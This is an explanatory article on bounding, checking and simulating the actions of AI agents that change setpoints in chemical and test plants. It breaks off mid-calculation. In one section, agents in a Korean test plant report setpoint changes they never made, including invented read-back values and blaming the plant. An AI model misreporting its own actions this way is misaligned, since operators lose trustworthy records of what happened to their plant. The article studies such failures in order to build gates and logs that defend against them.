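# Safety constraints on AI agents in industrial control: bounded, observable and reversible actions

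## How a plant is controlled and where an AI agent enters

Industrial control keeps a physical process, such as a chemical reactor, a distillation column or the air supply of a factory hall, at the conditions its operators want. Conventional automation has done most of this work for decades, and researchers and some companies are now adding AI agents on top of it. An agent here is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions on a plant, such as changing a heater's target temperature, starting a spare pump or cutting the feed. A wrong choice can wreck equipment or hurt people, so engineers need ways to keep an agent within validated limits, check what it does and, where possible, undo its actions. These methods depend on the control system that the agent joins.

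### One control loop

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a chemical plant for testing AI agents. The plant's reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and gives off hydrogen, which leaves through a vent valve. A sensor measures the reactor's pressure and sends the value to a controller, which compares it with the setpoint, or target value, of 3.0 bar. When the pressure is too high, the controller opens the valve further, more hydrogen escapes, and the next measurement shows the drop in pressure. This cycle of measurement and adjustment is called a control loop. The simulated controllers repeat it once a minute.

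The rule inside the controller is short. With the error $e$ = setpoint − measurement, the valve position is

$$u = b + K_p e + I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{K_p}{T_i}\, e .$$

Here $b$ is the usual valve position. The term $K_p e$ reacts immediately and in proportion to the error. $K_p$ is negative in this loop because a pressure above the setpoint must open the valve. The term $I$ keeps growing as long as an error lasts, which removes small offsets that the first term would leave. $T_i$ is 18 minutes for this loop, so under a constant error $I$ adds as much every 18 minutes as the first term added immediately. When the valve reaches the end of its travel, the loop can do no more to reduce the error, and engineers call the controller saturated.

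### The layers above the loop

The simulated plant has eight such loops, and a refinery has many more. Together they form the regulatory layer, the fast conventional controllers that hold process variables at their setpoints. A slower supervisory layer, human or automatic, chooses those setpoints and the operating mode. According to course slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), the supervisory layer also monitors the loops below it and keeps them from saturating. Above the supervisory layer, production planning determines what the plant should make and how much.

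Another set of NTNU slides uses a bicycle to illustrate the division of labour. Keeping the bicycle upright by shifting one's weight is regulatory control, following the road half a metre from its edge is supervisory control, and choosing the road is optimisation. The layers differ mainly in speed. In a plant, the regulatory layer carries out a supervisory decision within seconds, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023). If the upper layer changed the targets before the lower one had caught up, the two would interfere with each other. To avoid this, the lower loops should respond at least five times faster than the layer above, according to *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024).

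Software can do the work of the supervisory layer. Model predictive control, for instance, uses a model of the process to calculate the next control moves. But according to NTNU's *Supervisory control*, it is much less common than engineers expected around 1990, and manual control is still widespread. In many plants, a person in front of screens therefore does most of the supervisory work, and the newer AI agents take over part of that person's job.

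### What happens when a variable keeps rising

Suppose the reactor's vent valve degrades until it can open to only a fifth of its range. Hydrogen builds up. The controller signals the valve to open wider, but the valve cannot, and the controller's output saturates.

An alarm comes first, signalling to the operator that a measurement has crossed a threshold. Neither the alarm nor the click that acknowledges it changes anything in the process. The alarm gives the operator time to find the cause and respond, for instance by cutting the feed. That can be hard, because one fault often sets off many alarms in quick succession. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) includes these alarm floods among the reasons for wanting more automatic help.

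If the pressure in the simulated plant reaches 4.00 bar, it triggers an interlock, an automatic rule that forces equipment into a fixed position regardless of the controllers' commands. This interlock turns off the reactor's heating and commands the vent valve and a separate blowdown valve to open fully. It leaves the feed running because the reaction and the incoming liquid both absorb heat. The interlock stays latched until the pressure has fallen below 3.80 bar and someone has requested a reset. If the pressure reaches 4.35 bar, it triggers a trip, an automatic protective shutdown of equipment or a process. The trip also restricts the feed to 40% and stops the plant.

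In the simulation, all these protective functions belong to the safety instrumented system, which has separate sensors, logic and valves that bring the process to a safe state when a dangerous limit is reached. Real plants also run less critical interlocks, such as those that protect a product or a pump, in the ordinary control system. A sensor fault shows why the separation matters. If the controller's pressure reading is 1.2 bar too low, the controller steers the reading to 3.0 bar while the true pressure rises toward 4.2 bar, and an alarm that depends on the same reading does not sound. The interlock at 4.00 bar still acts, because Vyas and Mercangöz have it use the true pressure. They chose their thresholds for the benchmark and did not derive them from a hazard study, so the thresholds are no guide to a real reactor. A correct protective command also cannot free a valve that has physically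 failed.

### Two kinds of agent

Reinforcement learning produced the older kind of agent. A program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and eventually settles on a policy, a rule that turns measurements into actions. Researchers have trained such controllers for single units, including reactors and crystallisers. According to Vyas and colleagues, the controllers are not more widely used in industry because they need a lot of trial data, transfer poorly from one system to another and depend on a carefully designed reward. The trials usually take place on a model, since a half-trained controller should not experiment on a live reactor. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains that detailed models are often too slow to generate enough data. The paper uses reinforcement learning to improve operating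 recipes for a simulated polymerisation reactor, because the people who supervise the process benefit from a strategy they can read.

The newer kind is a language model with tools. It reads measurements, alarms and written procedures, reasons in text, and issues commands through a software interface. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let such agents change setpoints on a real test plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a chamber. A script prompted the agent every ten minutes. In one night's run, the agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% after the dew point climbed towards the upper part of its target band. In 12 of 14 runs across two tasks, the agents brought the controlled variable into its target band. The plant's conventional controller, not the agents, moved the valves, working towards the last setpoint it had received.

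The agents in the simulated acetone plant can do somewhat more. Vyas and Mercangöz let them change the eight setpoints and the feed rate, start standby pumps and request auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling, with at most three commands per plan. The agents cannot retune a controller, change a trip threshold or bypass an interlock. Each command passes through the protective logic before it reaches the equipment, so an active interlock overrides it.

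### Why language models sit above the regulatory layer

Response time is one reason. The agents in this simulation took between 8 and 405 seconds per decision on average, depending on the model and on how the software checked its proposals. That is fast enough for a setpoint that operators adjust once an hour, but it may be too slow for a pump failure. When the pump that returns liquid to the top of the distillation column stops, the simulated plant shuts down within seven minutes without intervention. The monitoring software needs up to two minutes to confirm the fault, so an agent that then took 405 seconds would answer after the shutdown. This problem did not show up in the experiment because the researchers paused the simulated clock during each decision. Faster models will help only partly, because when the quickest model tested was used with a simulation to check each proposal, the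 simulation took about 117 of the 147 minutes of total decision time.

The other reason is that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, as Du and Chan (2026) stress in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, and an answer can be plausible but wrong. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) gives examples: a model may invent a component name, propose something infeasible or ignore an actuator's limits. Control engineers can often prove that a conventional loop is stable, but they have no comparable proof for a language model.

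Putting the model at the supervisory layer eases both problems. Du and Chan describe the arrangement as a slow supervisor over a fast inner loop. The inner loop keeps the last setpoint between calls, so if an answer is late or fails, the valves remain under control with an old setpoint. A wrong answer produces a wrong setpoint, which other software can check before it reaches the process. However, a setpoint can be numerically valid and still lead the process towards a trip.

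The placement is a design choice, and at least one study does it differently. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a language model directly set the power of two heaters on a small laboratory rig and held the temperature about as well as a conventional controller. The rig warms slowly and can do little damage, which makes it a forgiving test.

### Advising, acting after approval and acting alone

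Russ Ford of Honeywell, a company that sells plant automation, said in BizTech's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026) that "an AI copilot advises; an AI agent acts." In practice, a system can also fall between the two and act only after an operator approves. Take a proposal to lower the reactor pressure setpoint from 3.0 to 2.8 bar. An advising system displays the proposal, and the operator decides whether to enter the new value. A system that acts after approval prepares the command and waits for the operator to release it. A system that acts alone writes the value, and the operator sees the change on the screen or in a log.

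One plant can mix these modes. Ford would let an agent update a logbook by itself but might require explicit human authorisation for a change to a critical process. He also wants people involved in safety-critical decisions, emergencies and any change to the operating envelope. His company has an interest in the subject, though here he argues for restraint. According to the trade publication TechTarget, industrial agents today mostly coordinate work by routing jobs, checking records and recommending next steps.

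Approval protects a plant only as far as the approver can judge the proposal. An operator with ten quiet minutes and a clear trend display can do so, but during an alarm flood the same operator may approve the proposal without assessing it. The fault also continues to develop while the agent waits for approval, which is the main argument for letting an agent act alone.

### What makes a plant different from office software

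The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines operational technology as programmable systems that detect or cause direct physical change. Unlike a document with a mistaken edit, a plant keeps changing while a mistake goes uncorrected.

The plant also responds slowly. In Joo and Kim's test plant, raising the supply-air setpoint by one degree eventually warms the chamber by 0.15 to 0.2 °C, with a time constant of about three hours. If the response is a simple exponential, only about 5% of that change, roughly 0.01 °C, has occurred when the agent is next prompted ten minutes later. An agent that sees no effect and keeps raising the setpoint will make the temperature overshoot hours later.

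Equipment is also coupled, so a fault in one unit can stop the plant through another. In the simulation without an agent, the degraded vent valve described above led to a shutdown almost three hours later, caused by too much liquid at the bottom of the distillation column rather than by reactor pressure. This probably happened because the interlock cuts the heating, so less isopropanol reacts and the unreacted isopropanol collects there. When Vyas and Mercangöz gave an unchecked agent the same fault, it repeatedly reduced the feed and changed the pressure setpoint. After the fault had cleared, the plant tripped because the level was too low in a different vessel, the drum that collects the condensed acetone.

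Some actions have results that no command can reverse, such as damage to a pump seal that has run dry. Even stopping the whole plant as a precaution costs money. The simulation assumes $20,000 for each stop, three quarters of it for the restart. Shutting down and starting up can also be hazardous, because both expose equipment to temperatures and pressures it rarely experiences and often require a lot of manual work.

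Because of these difficulties, engineers look for three properties in an agent's actions. An action is bounded when it lies inside the action envelope, the set of actions the agent may take in the plant's present state. Engineers draw up this envelope from documented operating limits. An action is observable when people can see and check what it is, the reasons for it and its effect, which requires measurements good enough to reveal the plant's condition. It is reversible when operators can undo its effects, starting from the state it produced, within a stated time and at a stated cost.

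## What it means for an action to be bounded

A tank can illustrate most of the limits that shape an action envelope. The tank holds 100 m³ when full, so each cubic metre adds one percentage point to its level. Liquid drains out at a constant 50 m³/h. The agent can set the inflow between 40 and 70 m³/h, in steps of at most 5 m³/h, and must wait 15 minutes between steps. The level has an operating limit of 80%, and at 95% a trip closes the inlet.

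### From the tank's rim to its normal range

A design limit is the most that a piece of equipment is built to withstand. For the tank, this is the rim, at 100%. For a pressure vessel, engineers take the limits from the equipment data. SAFTENG's *Difference in PSI safe upper lower design limits and SOPs operating limits*, a practitioner's guide, lists the maximum allowable working pressure, the maximum allowable temperature and the minimum design metal temperature.

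The trip point lies far enough inside the design limit for the protective equipment to act before the limit is reached. With the inflow at 70 m³/h, the last 5 m³ of the tank take 15 minutes to fill. If the drain also clogs, they take just over four minutes, so the level sensor and the inlet valve together must respond in less time than that.

The operating limit, which many plants call the safe operating limit, comes from a hazard study. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule of the US workplace safety regulator, requires employers to record safe upper and lower limits for temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions, and to evaluate the consequences of deviating from them. It also requires a hazard analysis by a team that includes at least one employee with experience of the process. One accepted method is the hazard and operability study, in which the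 team examines each part of the process for what would happen if a flow, level or temperature were higher or lower than intended. For the tank, the team might find that an upstream unit can send 15 m³ into it when that unit shuts down. This would raise the level from 80% to no more than 95%, and the team would record this as the reason for the limit.

The normal operating window lies well inside the operating limit and is where the process makes a good product without trouble. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* gives the example of a temperature between 100 and 120 °C. Engineers set the window from product requirements, commissioning tests and experience. Processes sometimes move outside it, and Ogle and Walters (2021) argue in *Writing in the Margins* that a facility needs to know where temporary operation outside the window is tolerable.

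The alarm point marks where an operator should step in, and where it is set depends on how long the operator takes to respond. If the inflow were 70 m³/h, an alarm at 75% would give the tank's operator 15 minutes before the level reached the operating limit. An operator who needs half an hour to find the cause would want the alarm at 70%.

Plants do not use these names consistently. SAFTENG reads OSHA's "safe upper and lower limits" as design limits, separate from the operating limits in the procedures. Some plants keep all their limits in one table, and Chemical Processing warns that a badly designed combined table leaves readers unsure whether a number is a safe limit, an operating limit or an alarm point. Emerson's *Operational Limits Practical Guide*, a vendor's document, uses one word, "boundary", for limits whose breach can mean anything from inefficient operation to a loss of containment.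 An engineer who copies the agent's permitted range from the wrong column may let the agent raise a vessel to its maximum working pressure, and the software will accept every value on the way.

Some damage also builds up too slowly for alarms and trips to catch. A pipe may corrode faster at a slightly higher temperature and fail a year later. The American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice for such damage, *Integrity Operating Windows, Second Edition* (2021), defines these windows as limits on process variables that can affect the equipment if operation stays outside the limits for a predetermined time. Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) describes the practice's three classes of limit by how fast the damage occurs. Equipment typically deteriorates within hours to days beyond a critical limit, and within weeks to months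 beyond a standard limit. Informational limits are for tracking damage over the long term.

These windows matter for an agent that tries to save energy or raise output, because the best value for its goal is often at the edge of the permitted range, and the agent may hold the process there for months. To enforce a standard limit, the software around the agent must therefore check both the latest reading and how long the variable has been beyond the limit.

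### When a limit counts as validated

A limit is validated when someone has checked that its basis holds for the current plant. The pressure thresholds in the acetone simulation have not been checked in this way. For the real tank, a commissioning engineer would measure the drain rate, test that the inlet valve closes at 95% and confirm that the level sensor agrees with a manual measurement.

Limits also need to be revalidated over time. OSHA requires a team to update and revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years, so that it matches the current process, and requires the employer to certify every year that the operating procedures are current. If a larger upstream unit can now send 25 m³ into the tank, the 80% limit is no longer justified, even though the tank itself has not changed.

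Joo and Kim keep such dependencies visible in their description of the Korean test plant by recording each assumption separately, with a status that changes when a measurement confirms it. The plant's software assumes an atmospheric pressure of 1013 hPa, and four calculated quantities depend on this figure. Six quantities depend on two flow sensors that the operators trust while a re-check is pending. If a sensor turns out to be wrong, engineers can see which values they must recompute. They would also need to review any limit on those values.

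Inspectioneering's *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (2024) reports that sites often define integrity windows without setting up a full programme to manage them, and that the programmes they do start tend to lapse. An experienced operator may know that a number in an old table is wrong and stay clear of it, but an agent's software that loads the same table lacks that information unless someone supplies it.

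### The action envelope

The limits so far apply to the plant. The action envelope applies to commands, and it changes with the plant's condition. For an agent that controls one variable, engineers can write it as a set of permitted new values $v$:

$$A(x,m,h)=\{\,v:\; v_{\min}\le v\le v_{\max},\;\; |v-v_0|\le \Delta,\;\; t-t_{\text{last}}\ge w,\;\; S+|v-v_0|\le C\,\}$$

Here $x$ is the state of the plant, $m$ is its operating mode and $h$ is the record of recent commands. The present value is $v_0$, the largest permitted step is $\Delta$, and the agent must wait a time $w$ after its last change at $t_{\text{last}}$. $S$ is the total of the agent's earlier changes, and $C$ is the most they may add up to. All the limits may depend on $x$ and $m$. Each variable has its own set, except those the agent may not change, which have none.

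The tank's inflow must stay between $v_{\min}=40$ and $v_{\max}=70$ m³/h. The agent can change it by at most $\Delta=5$ m³/h at a time and must wait $w=15$ minutes between changes. There is no cumulative limit yet. From an inflow of 50 m³/h, the agent may choose any value from 45 to 55, and from 68 it may choose any value from 63 to 70. The step limit and waiting time together limit the rate of change, so an increase from 50 to 70 m³/h takes four steps and at least 45 minutes. Some plants also set an hourly limit.

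A cumulative limit restricts drift that builds up over many small steps. The formula above adds up all movement in either direction, which also stops an agent from wearing out the valve by switching between 50 and 55 all day. Engineers can instead count only the net distance from the starting value, which leaves the agent free to correct itself but allows the switching.

A range that is safe in one operating mode can be dangerous in another. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary includes start-up, normal operation, shutdown, product transitions and equipment cleaning among these modes (AIChE, 2024). If a crew closes the tank's drain to clean the pipe behind it, even the lowest permitted inflow, 40 m³/h, will raise the level from 60% to the trip in less than 53 minutes. The envelope for cleaning must therefore allow an inflow of zero, and perhaps no other value.

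Human commands need precedence because people know things that the sensors do not measure. An operator who hears a pump rattle may cut the inflow, and an agent that monitors only the falling level would increase the inflow again a few minutes later. A rule that blocks the agent for some time after any human change prevents this.

The check on whether the plant's state permits an action can be a single comparison. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) describes a software demonstration built around one water tank. When an outside application asked to close the inlet valve, the software granted the request only if the water level was above the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum thresholds.

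Rules that are sensible separately can also combine to leave no permitted action. Suppose engineers add a rule that the inflow may not exceed 50 m³/h once the level has reached 80%. If the inflow is 70 m³/h at that moment, the new rule requires 50 or less but the step limit allows nothing below 65, so no command satisfies both. Engineers can avoid this by exempting reductions from the step limit, or by making the agent reduce the inflow before the level reaches 80%.

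### Permitted steps that lead to a trip

With an inflow $q$ in m³/h, the tank's level $L$ in percent follows

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=q-50 .$$

Held at 70 m³/h, a permitted value, the inflow raises the level by 20 points an hour. From 60%, the tank passes its operating limit after one hour and reaches the trip after

$$\frac{95-60}{70-50}=1.75\ \text{hours}.$$

The step limit only delays this. Suppose the tank starts at 60% with an inflow of 50 m³/h, and the agent raises the inflow to 55, 60, 65 and then 70 as quickly as the rules allow. The level is 67.5% when the agent takes the fourth step, 45 minutes after the first. It passes 80% about 38 minutes later and reaches the trip level about two hours and eight minutes after the first step. All four commands are inside the envelope and the agent sends none in the last 82 minutes, so software that checks only commands has nothing to reject.

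A limit on actions restricts what the agent may command, while a limit on states restricts which conditions the plant may enter. Software can completely enforce limits on actions by checking each command against numerical bounds and blocking any that fall outside them. It can't enforce limits on states as completely, because the plant's state also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. For example, if the drain slows from 50 to 45 m³/h while the inflow stays at 50, the tank level rises from 60% to the trip point in seven hours without any action by the agent.

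Engineers could cap the inflow at 50 m³/h, which keeps the level from rising as long as the drain works. But the agent could then never refill the tank, which may be what they wanted it to do. The other approach is to keep the wider range and predict the level before admitting each command.

### Limits in a prompt and limits in code

When the agent is a language model, an engineer can write in its instructions that the inflow must not exceed 70 m³/h. The model reads this limit along with its goal, the plant's description and the latest measurements, and usually takes it into account. But the instruction alone doesn't prevent the model from issuing a command of 75 m³/h if it overlooks the limit or misreads a unit. A gate is a check outside the agent that admits or rejects each command. It would reject this one for exceeding 70 m³/h, regardless of the model's reasoning.

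Joo and Kim's tests on recorded data suggest how much text in a prompt can achieve. They gave four models nine tasks taken from the plant's records, each with a plausible mistake to avoid. The models avoided the main mistake in about 60% of trials when the prompt gave only the names and units of the measurements, and in about 80% when it included a long description of the plant. When the models could look up the operating journal with a search tool, they used the tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. The tasks tested interpretation, and the description largely contained the answers, so these figures do not measure how well models obey limits. They are still a reason not to rely on a limit that the agent has to remember or look up.

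Writing limits in the prompt is useful all the same. An agent that knows its range wastes fewer commands and can plan within it.

### The safety layer at the Korean plant

In the same study, every command from the agent to a real plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research passed through a safety layer whose code was the same in every run. The layer checked whether the agent was allowed to change the setpoint it had named, then whether the new value was within the permitted range, and then whether a person had recently written to the plant. Finally, it applied the rules that the plant's software uses for any automated change: absolute limits, step size, hourly and cumulative limits, and a waiting time. If the command passed, the layer wrote the value to the controller and read it back. This confirmed that the controller had the new value, but not that the air in the chamber had responded.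 The layer recorded both accepted and refused commands.

In each of Joo and Kim's 14 live runs, the agent could change one setpoint. In eight runs, it had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C, using a humidity setpoint between 3% and 7%. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, give or take 0.3 °C, using a supply-air setpoint between 15 and 21 °C. Most runs used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, but some of the dew-point runs used the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol.

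The agents knew the goal but not which setpoint they could use or what its limits were. They had to learn this from refusals. Of the 61 commands that reached the layer, it refused 25:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water setpoint, not allowed in the run | 11 |
| Desiccant-rotor setpoint, not allowed in the run | 3 |
| Fan setpoint, not allowed in the run | 1 |
| Cumulative change too large | 9 |
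| Step too large | 1 |

The 41% refusal rate is high partly because of the decision to withhold the limits. The 11 chilled-water commands fell outside the envelope because the agents were following sound advice in the plant's own description to adjust that setpoint together with the supply air. As Joo and Kim point out, an agent that knows how equipment is connected will try to adjust every setpoint connected to its goal, and without an independent layer those commands would have gone to the controller.

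The range check, the hourly limit and the waiting time refused nothing, so the runs never exercised them. No person sent the plant a command during any run, so the runs also did not test whether human commands take precedence.

In all eight dew-point runs, the half-hour average of the dew point entered the band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command and stayed there until the run ended. The temperature task was harder, and four of its six runs reached the band, 57 to 65 minutes after the first command. The other two started on weekdays, when other researchers' experiments had left the chamber warmer than its equilibrium. The layer's refusals helped to end one of these after 41 minutes. The agent had used up its cumulative limit but kept asking for more, and the run stopped after five refusals in a row. The cumulative limit was 3 °C, but raising the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C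 eventually takes 3 to 4 °C of setpoint change, so the agent could barely reach its target within its limits, if at all, although the lower edge of the band required a smaller change.

In the other failed run, the agent issued no command for three hours, but its messages described five setpoint changes, four with invented read-back values. Twice it noticed that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant. In at least four of the 14 runs, agents reported changes they had not made. The layer's log was correct throughout, so Joo and Kim want it, rather than the agent's account, to be the record.

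The agent's 12 successes in 14 runs are weaker evidence of skill than they appear. By the paper's figures, raising the supply-air temperature by 3 °C should warm the chamber by less than 0.2 °C in the first hour if the response is a simple exponential, but in four runs the chamber warmed by at least 0.3 °C in about that time. It may already have been warming, or it may respond faster at first than the simple model predicts. Joo and Kim report no comparison runs with the setpoint left alone, so it is uncertain how much the agent contributed to the successes. The evidence for the layer is firmer, because every setpoint change during the runs went through it and every run ended with the original setpoint restored.

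### A standard procedure for requests

The Korean layer belongs to one plant, but NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has published a general procedure for requests from outside the control system. NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* dates this recommendation, NE 178, to 10 March 2025. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* says NE 178 describes how recommendations from external software can enter the core control system without endangering the plant's safety or availability. That software may be a conventional optimiser or an AI agent.

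*An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System* (Zhao, Schoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation of the procedure on one industrial computer. When an agent asks to raise a tank's inflow by 10%, for example, the system first identifies the sender and checks whether that sender may make such a request. It then checks that the request is complete and translates "raise the inflow" into the specific setpoint in the controller. A request with no defined translation fails at this step. Requests that pass these steps wait in a queue.

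When a request's turn comes, the system checks whether the plant is ready for it, based on factors such as the operating mode, active warnings and whether required staff are present. It then calculates the new value and compares it with the permitted range. The request works out to 55 at an inflow of 50 m³/h, which is within the range, but to 71.5 at 65 m³/h, which is outside it. Both checks happen after the request has waited in the queue, so the system tests an old request against the plant's current state.

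A request that changes several values succeeds or fails as a whole. If a recipe needs more of ingredient A, it needs proportionally more of the others, and carrying out only part of the request would spoil the mixture.

Zhao and colleagues tested eight cases in a laboratory, with operators triggering the requests by hand. The system accepted a valid request to set a stirrer to 700 revolutions per minute. It rejected an unknown user, an operator without permission, an incomplete request, an undefined change, a request made while a key person was absent and an out-of-range value. The eighth case was an empty queue. Testing each function once shows that each check exists, but gives little evidence of how reliable the checks are under load or with unusual requests. Zhao and colleagues write that industry has not yet fully put the procedure into practice.

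The published design exempts an optimiser that runs on the same computer from the identity and permission check, because only the system's manager can install it. An AI agent in that position would skip the step that decides what it may change, although the later checks would still apply. The design also describes no limits on steps, rates or cumulative change. Another recommendation, NAMUR's NE 194, partly fills this gap for external control applications by including configurable limits on values and gradients (rates of change) in its validity check.

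The two systems also differ in how much a refusal reveals. Under NE 178, the sender learns the status of a request but no internal details of the plant, which protects the operator's know-how and limits what an intruder can learn. The Korean agents could infer their limits from the refusals and adapt. An engineer who follows NE 178 may therefore want to give a trusted agent its limits in advance.

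### Who may widen the envelope

Limits in code protect a plant only while the code stays as the engineers approved it. Zhao and colleagues provide a tool that lets users edit the rules for checking requests. Changing a single number could raise the tank's maximum inflow from 70 to 90 m³/h. The level would then rise twice as fast at full inflow, and an alarm that used to give the operator 15 minutes' warning would give less than eight.

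Plants handle such decisions through management of change, a formal review before anyone alters equipment, technology or procedures. Under OSHA's rule, the review must cover the technical basis of the change, its effect on safety and health, any changes needed to procedures, its duration and who must authorise it. The employer must inform and train the affected workers before start-up, and update any recorded limits that the change affects. If a modification is large enough to alter the safety information, the rule also requires a safety review before hazardous chemicals enter the process.

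The rule does not mention AI agents and would not cover a water tank. In a plant that it does cover, however, widening the envelope changes how the technology operates the process, so there seems to be no good reason to exempt that change from review. The agent can propose the change and supply data for it, but it should not have write access to the gate's configuration, because the limits would not effectively constrain an agent that could edit them.

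When an agent's model is replaced, the new model needs fresh tests before it takes over, unless the gate also protects the operating limit. OSHA exempts a "replacement in kind", one that satisfies the design specification, from management of change. A plant owner could argue that a new language model behind an unchanged gate qualifies because the permitted commands are the same, but two models can use those commands differently. In the tank example, one model might raise the inflow to 70 m³/h and bring it back down in time, while its successor leaves it there until the trip. The gate would admit every command from both, so without protection for the operating limit, the specification has to cover the agent's behaviour.

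## Checking what an action will do before it is carried out

Four permitted steps could take the tank to its trip because the envelope limits the inflow, while the trip depends on the level, which reflects all the inflow so far. The simulated acetone plant has the same gap. Vyas and Mercangöz let agents choose a reactor pressure setpoint between 2.5 and 3.4 bar, well below the interlock at 4.00 bar, but warn that such ranges do not guarantee a safe path for the process. To protect a level or a pressure, a gate has to predict how a command will change it over time.

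### The safe set

If a tank's operating limit is 80%, a level sensor reading of 75% can be safe or unsafe, depending on the inflow. At an inflow of 50 m³/h, the level stays at 75%. At 70 m³/h, the level will exceed the limit because the agent can reduce the inflow by only 5 m³/h every 15 minutes. The level rises another 7.5 points, to a peak of 82.5%, before the inflow is down to 50 m³/h.

A plant can be within its operating limits and still be unable to stay there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. A safe set excludes such states by including only plant states within the operating limits from which some permitted sequence of actions keeps the plant within them.

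The property behind this is controlled invariance: from every state in the set, at least one permitted action leads to another state in the set. Let $X$ be the states inside the operating limits, $A(x)$ the actions that the envelope permits in state $x$, and $f(x,u)$ the state that action $u$ produces by the next decision. A safe set $S$ then satisfies

$$S\subseteq X,\qquad \forall x\in S\;\;\exists u\in A(x):\; f(x,u)\in S ,$$

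and the plant must also stay within $X$ between decisions. Since the next state is again in $S$, the same argument applies at the next decision and at every one after that. The state $x$ has to include everything the future depends on. For the tank, that means the level, the present inflow and the time since the last change.

Engineers can find the tank's largest safe set by working backwards. Suppose the agent is free to make a change now. From an inflow of 55 m³/h it can go straight to 50, so any level up to 80% is safe. From 60 it must first spend 15 minutes at 55, which adds 1.25 points, so the highest safe level is 78.75%. The same reasoning gives 76.25% for an inflow of 65 and 72.5% for 70. (A tank that must not run dry would need a lower boundary too.)

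The calculation is rarely this short for a real process. The acetone plant's model has 113 variables, and Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) write in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that computing the safe set exactly takes too much computation to do in real time for nonlinear systems with many dimensions. Many gates therefore simulate each proposed action instead of calculating the safe set.

### A gate that simulates the proposal

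One of the gates that Vyas and Mercangöz built for the acetone plant first checks that the agent's commands exist and lie in their permitted ranges. It then copies the complete state of the plant, including any active faults, into a digital twin, a simulation model that predicts an action's effects. The gate simulates the next 30 minutes twice, once with the proposed commands and once with no new command. Both simulations leave out events scheduled for later, so a fault present at the start never clears during the forecast.

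The gate then tests the proposal. The predicted path must not cross a protective limit or set off a new alarm at either of the two highest priority levels. The conditions that called for a decision, such as an active alarm or a stopped pump, must return to normal and stay there for at least two minutes. If the proposal passes, the gate sends it to the plant. If it fails, the agent receives the reason and may try again, up to a total of four proposals.

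When no proposal restores normal operation, the gate ranks the proposals. A path without a trip ranks above one with a trip, and a later trip ranks above an earlier one. The gate breaks ties by choosing the path with fewer unsolved problems, then the one with less time outside the acceptable region, and finally the one with the smaller remaining deviation. It sends the best proposal only if that proposal does better than no action, and requests a new decision ten minutes later.

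A second gate from the same study first requires the agent to submit a record of its evidence, the hazard it is addressing and the procedures it has followed. The gate checks these against a log of plant data. A language model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. *ADMITBench* (2026), which describes this family of checks, makes them non-compensatory, so a good result on one cannot offset a failure on another. It also states that the framework is not a safety certificate.

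This gate runs its 30-minute forecast only after that. It rejects a proposal that would cross a protective limit or reduce the smallest safety margin by more than 0.2 compared with no action. A variable's margin is 1 at its normal value and 0 at its protective limit.

This rule can admit an unsafe proposal on the tank, where the protective limit is the trip at 95%. Suppose the level is 84% and the agent proposes to keep the inflow at its current 70 m³/h. The proposal is identical to no action, so the comparison shows no loss of margin. The forecast ends at 94%, just below the trip, and the gate admits the proposal. Fifteen minutes later the level is 89%, and it will reach 96.5% even with the fastest permitted reduction in inflow. If the agent had started reducing the inflow at once, the level would have peaked at 91.5%.

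### How far ahead the tank's gate must look

The same weakness appears with the stricter operating limit of 80%. The inflow stands at 70 m³/h, and the agent proposes to hold it for 15 more minutes. A gate that forecasts 30 minutes at constant inflow predicts a rise of

$$(70-50)\times 0.5 = 10\ \text{points},$$

so it admits the proposal at any level up to 70%.

Suppose the level is exactly 70%. The agent holds the inflow for its 15 minutes and then backs off as fast as the envelope allows:

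| Time (min) | Inflow (m³/h) | Rise (points) | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 70 | 5.00 | 75.00% |
| 15–30 | 65 | 3.75 | 78.75% |
| 30–45 | 60 | 2.50 | 81.25% |
| 45–60 | 55 | 1.25 | 82.50% |
| after 60 | 50 | 0 | 82.50% |

The level peaks at 82.5%, above the limit, although the agent made no mistakes after the first 15 minutes. The forecast's arithmetic was correct, but the forecast ended when the level was at 80% and still rising by 20 points an hour.

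At the next decision, the tank is at 75%. The gate predicts that the level will reach 85% if the inflow stays at 70 m³/h and 82.5% if the agent reduces it to 65 m³/h, so it rejects both, and no permitted command can pass. If the gate responds to a rejection by keeping the last setpoint, the inflow stays at 70 m³/h and the tank trips an hour later.

A terminal condition repairs this. It is a requirement on the state in which the forecast ends. For the tank, the gate simulates the proposal until the next decision, then simulates the back-off, and requires the level to stay at or below 80% until the inflow has reached 50 m³/h. At that point the plant can stay as it is indefinitely, provided the drain works. The total rise is now

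$$5 + 3.75 + 2.5 + 1.25 = 12.5\ \text{points},$$

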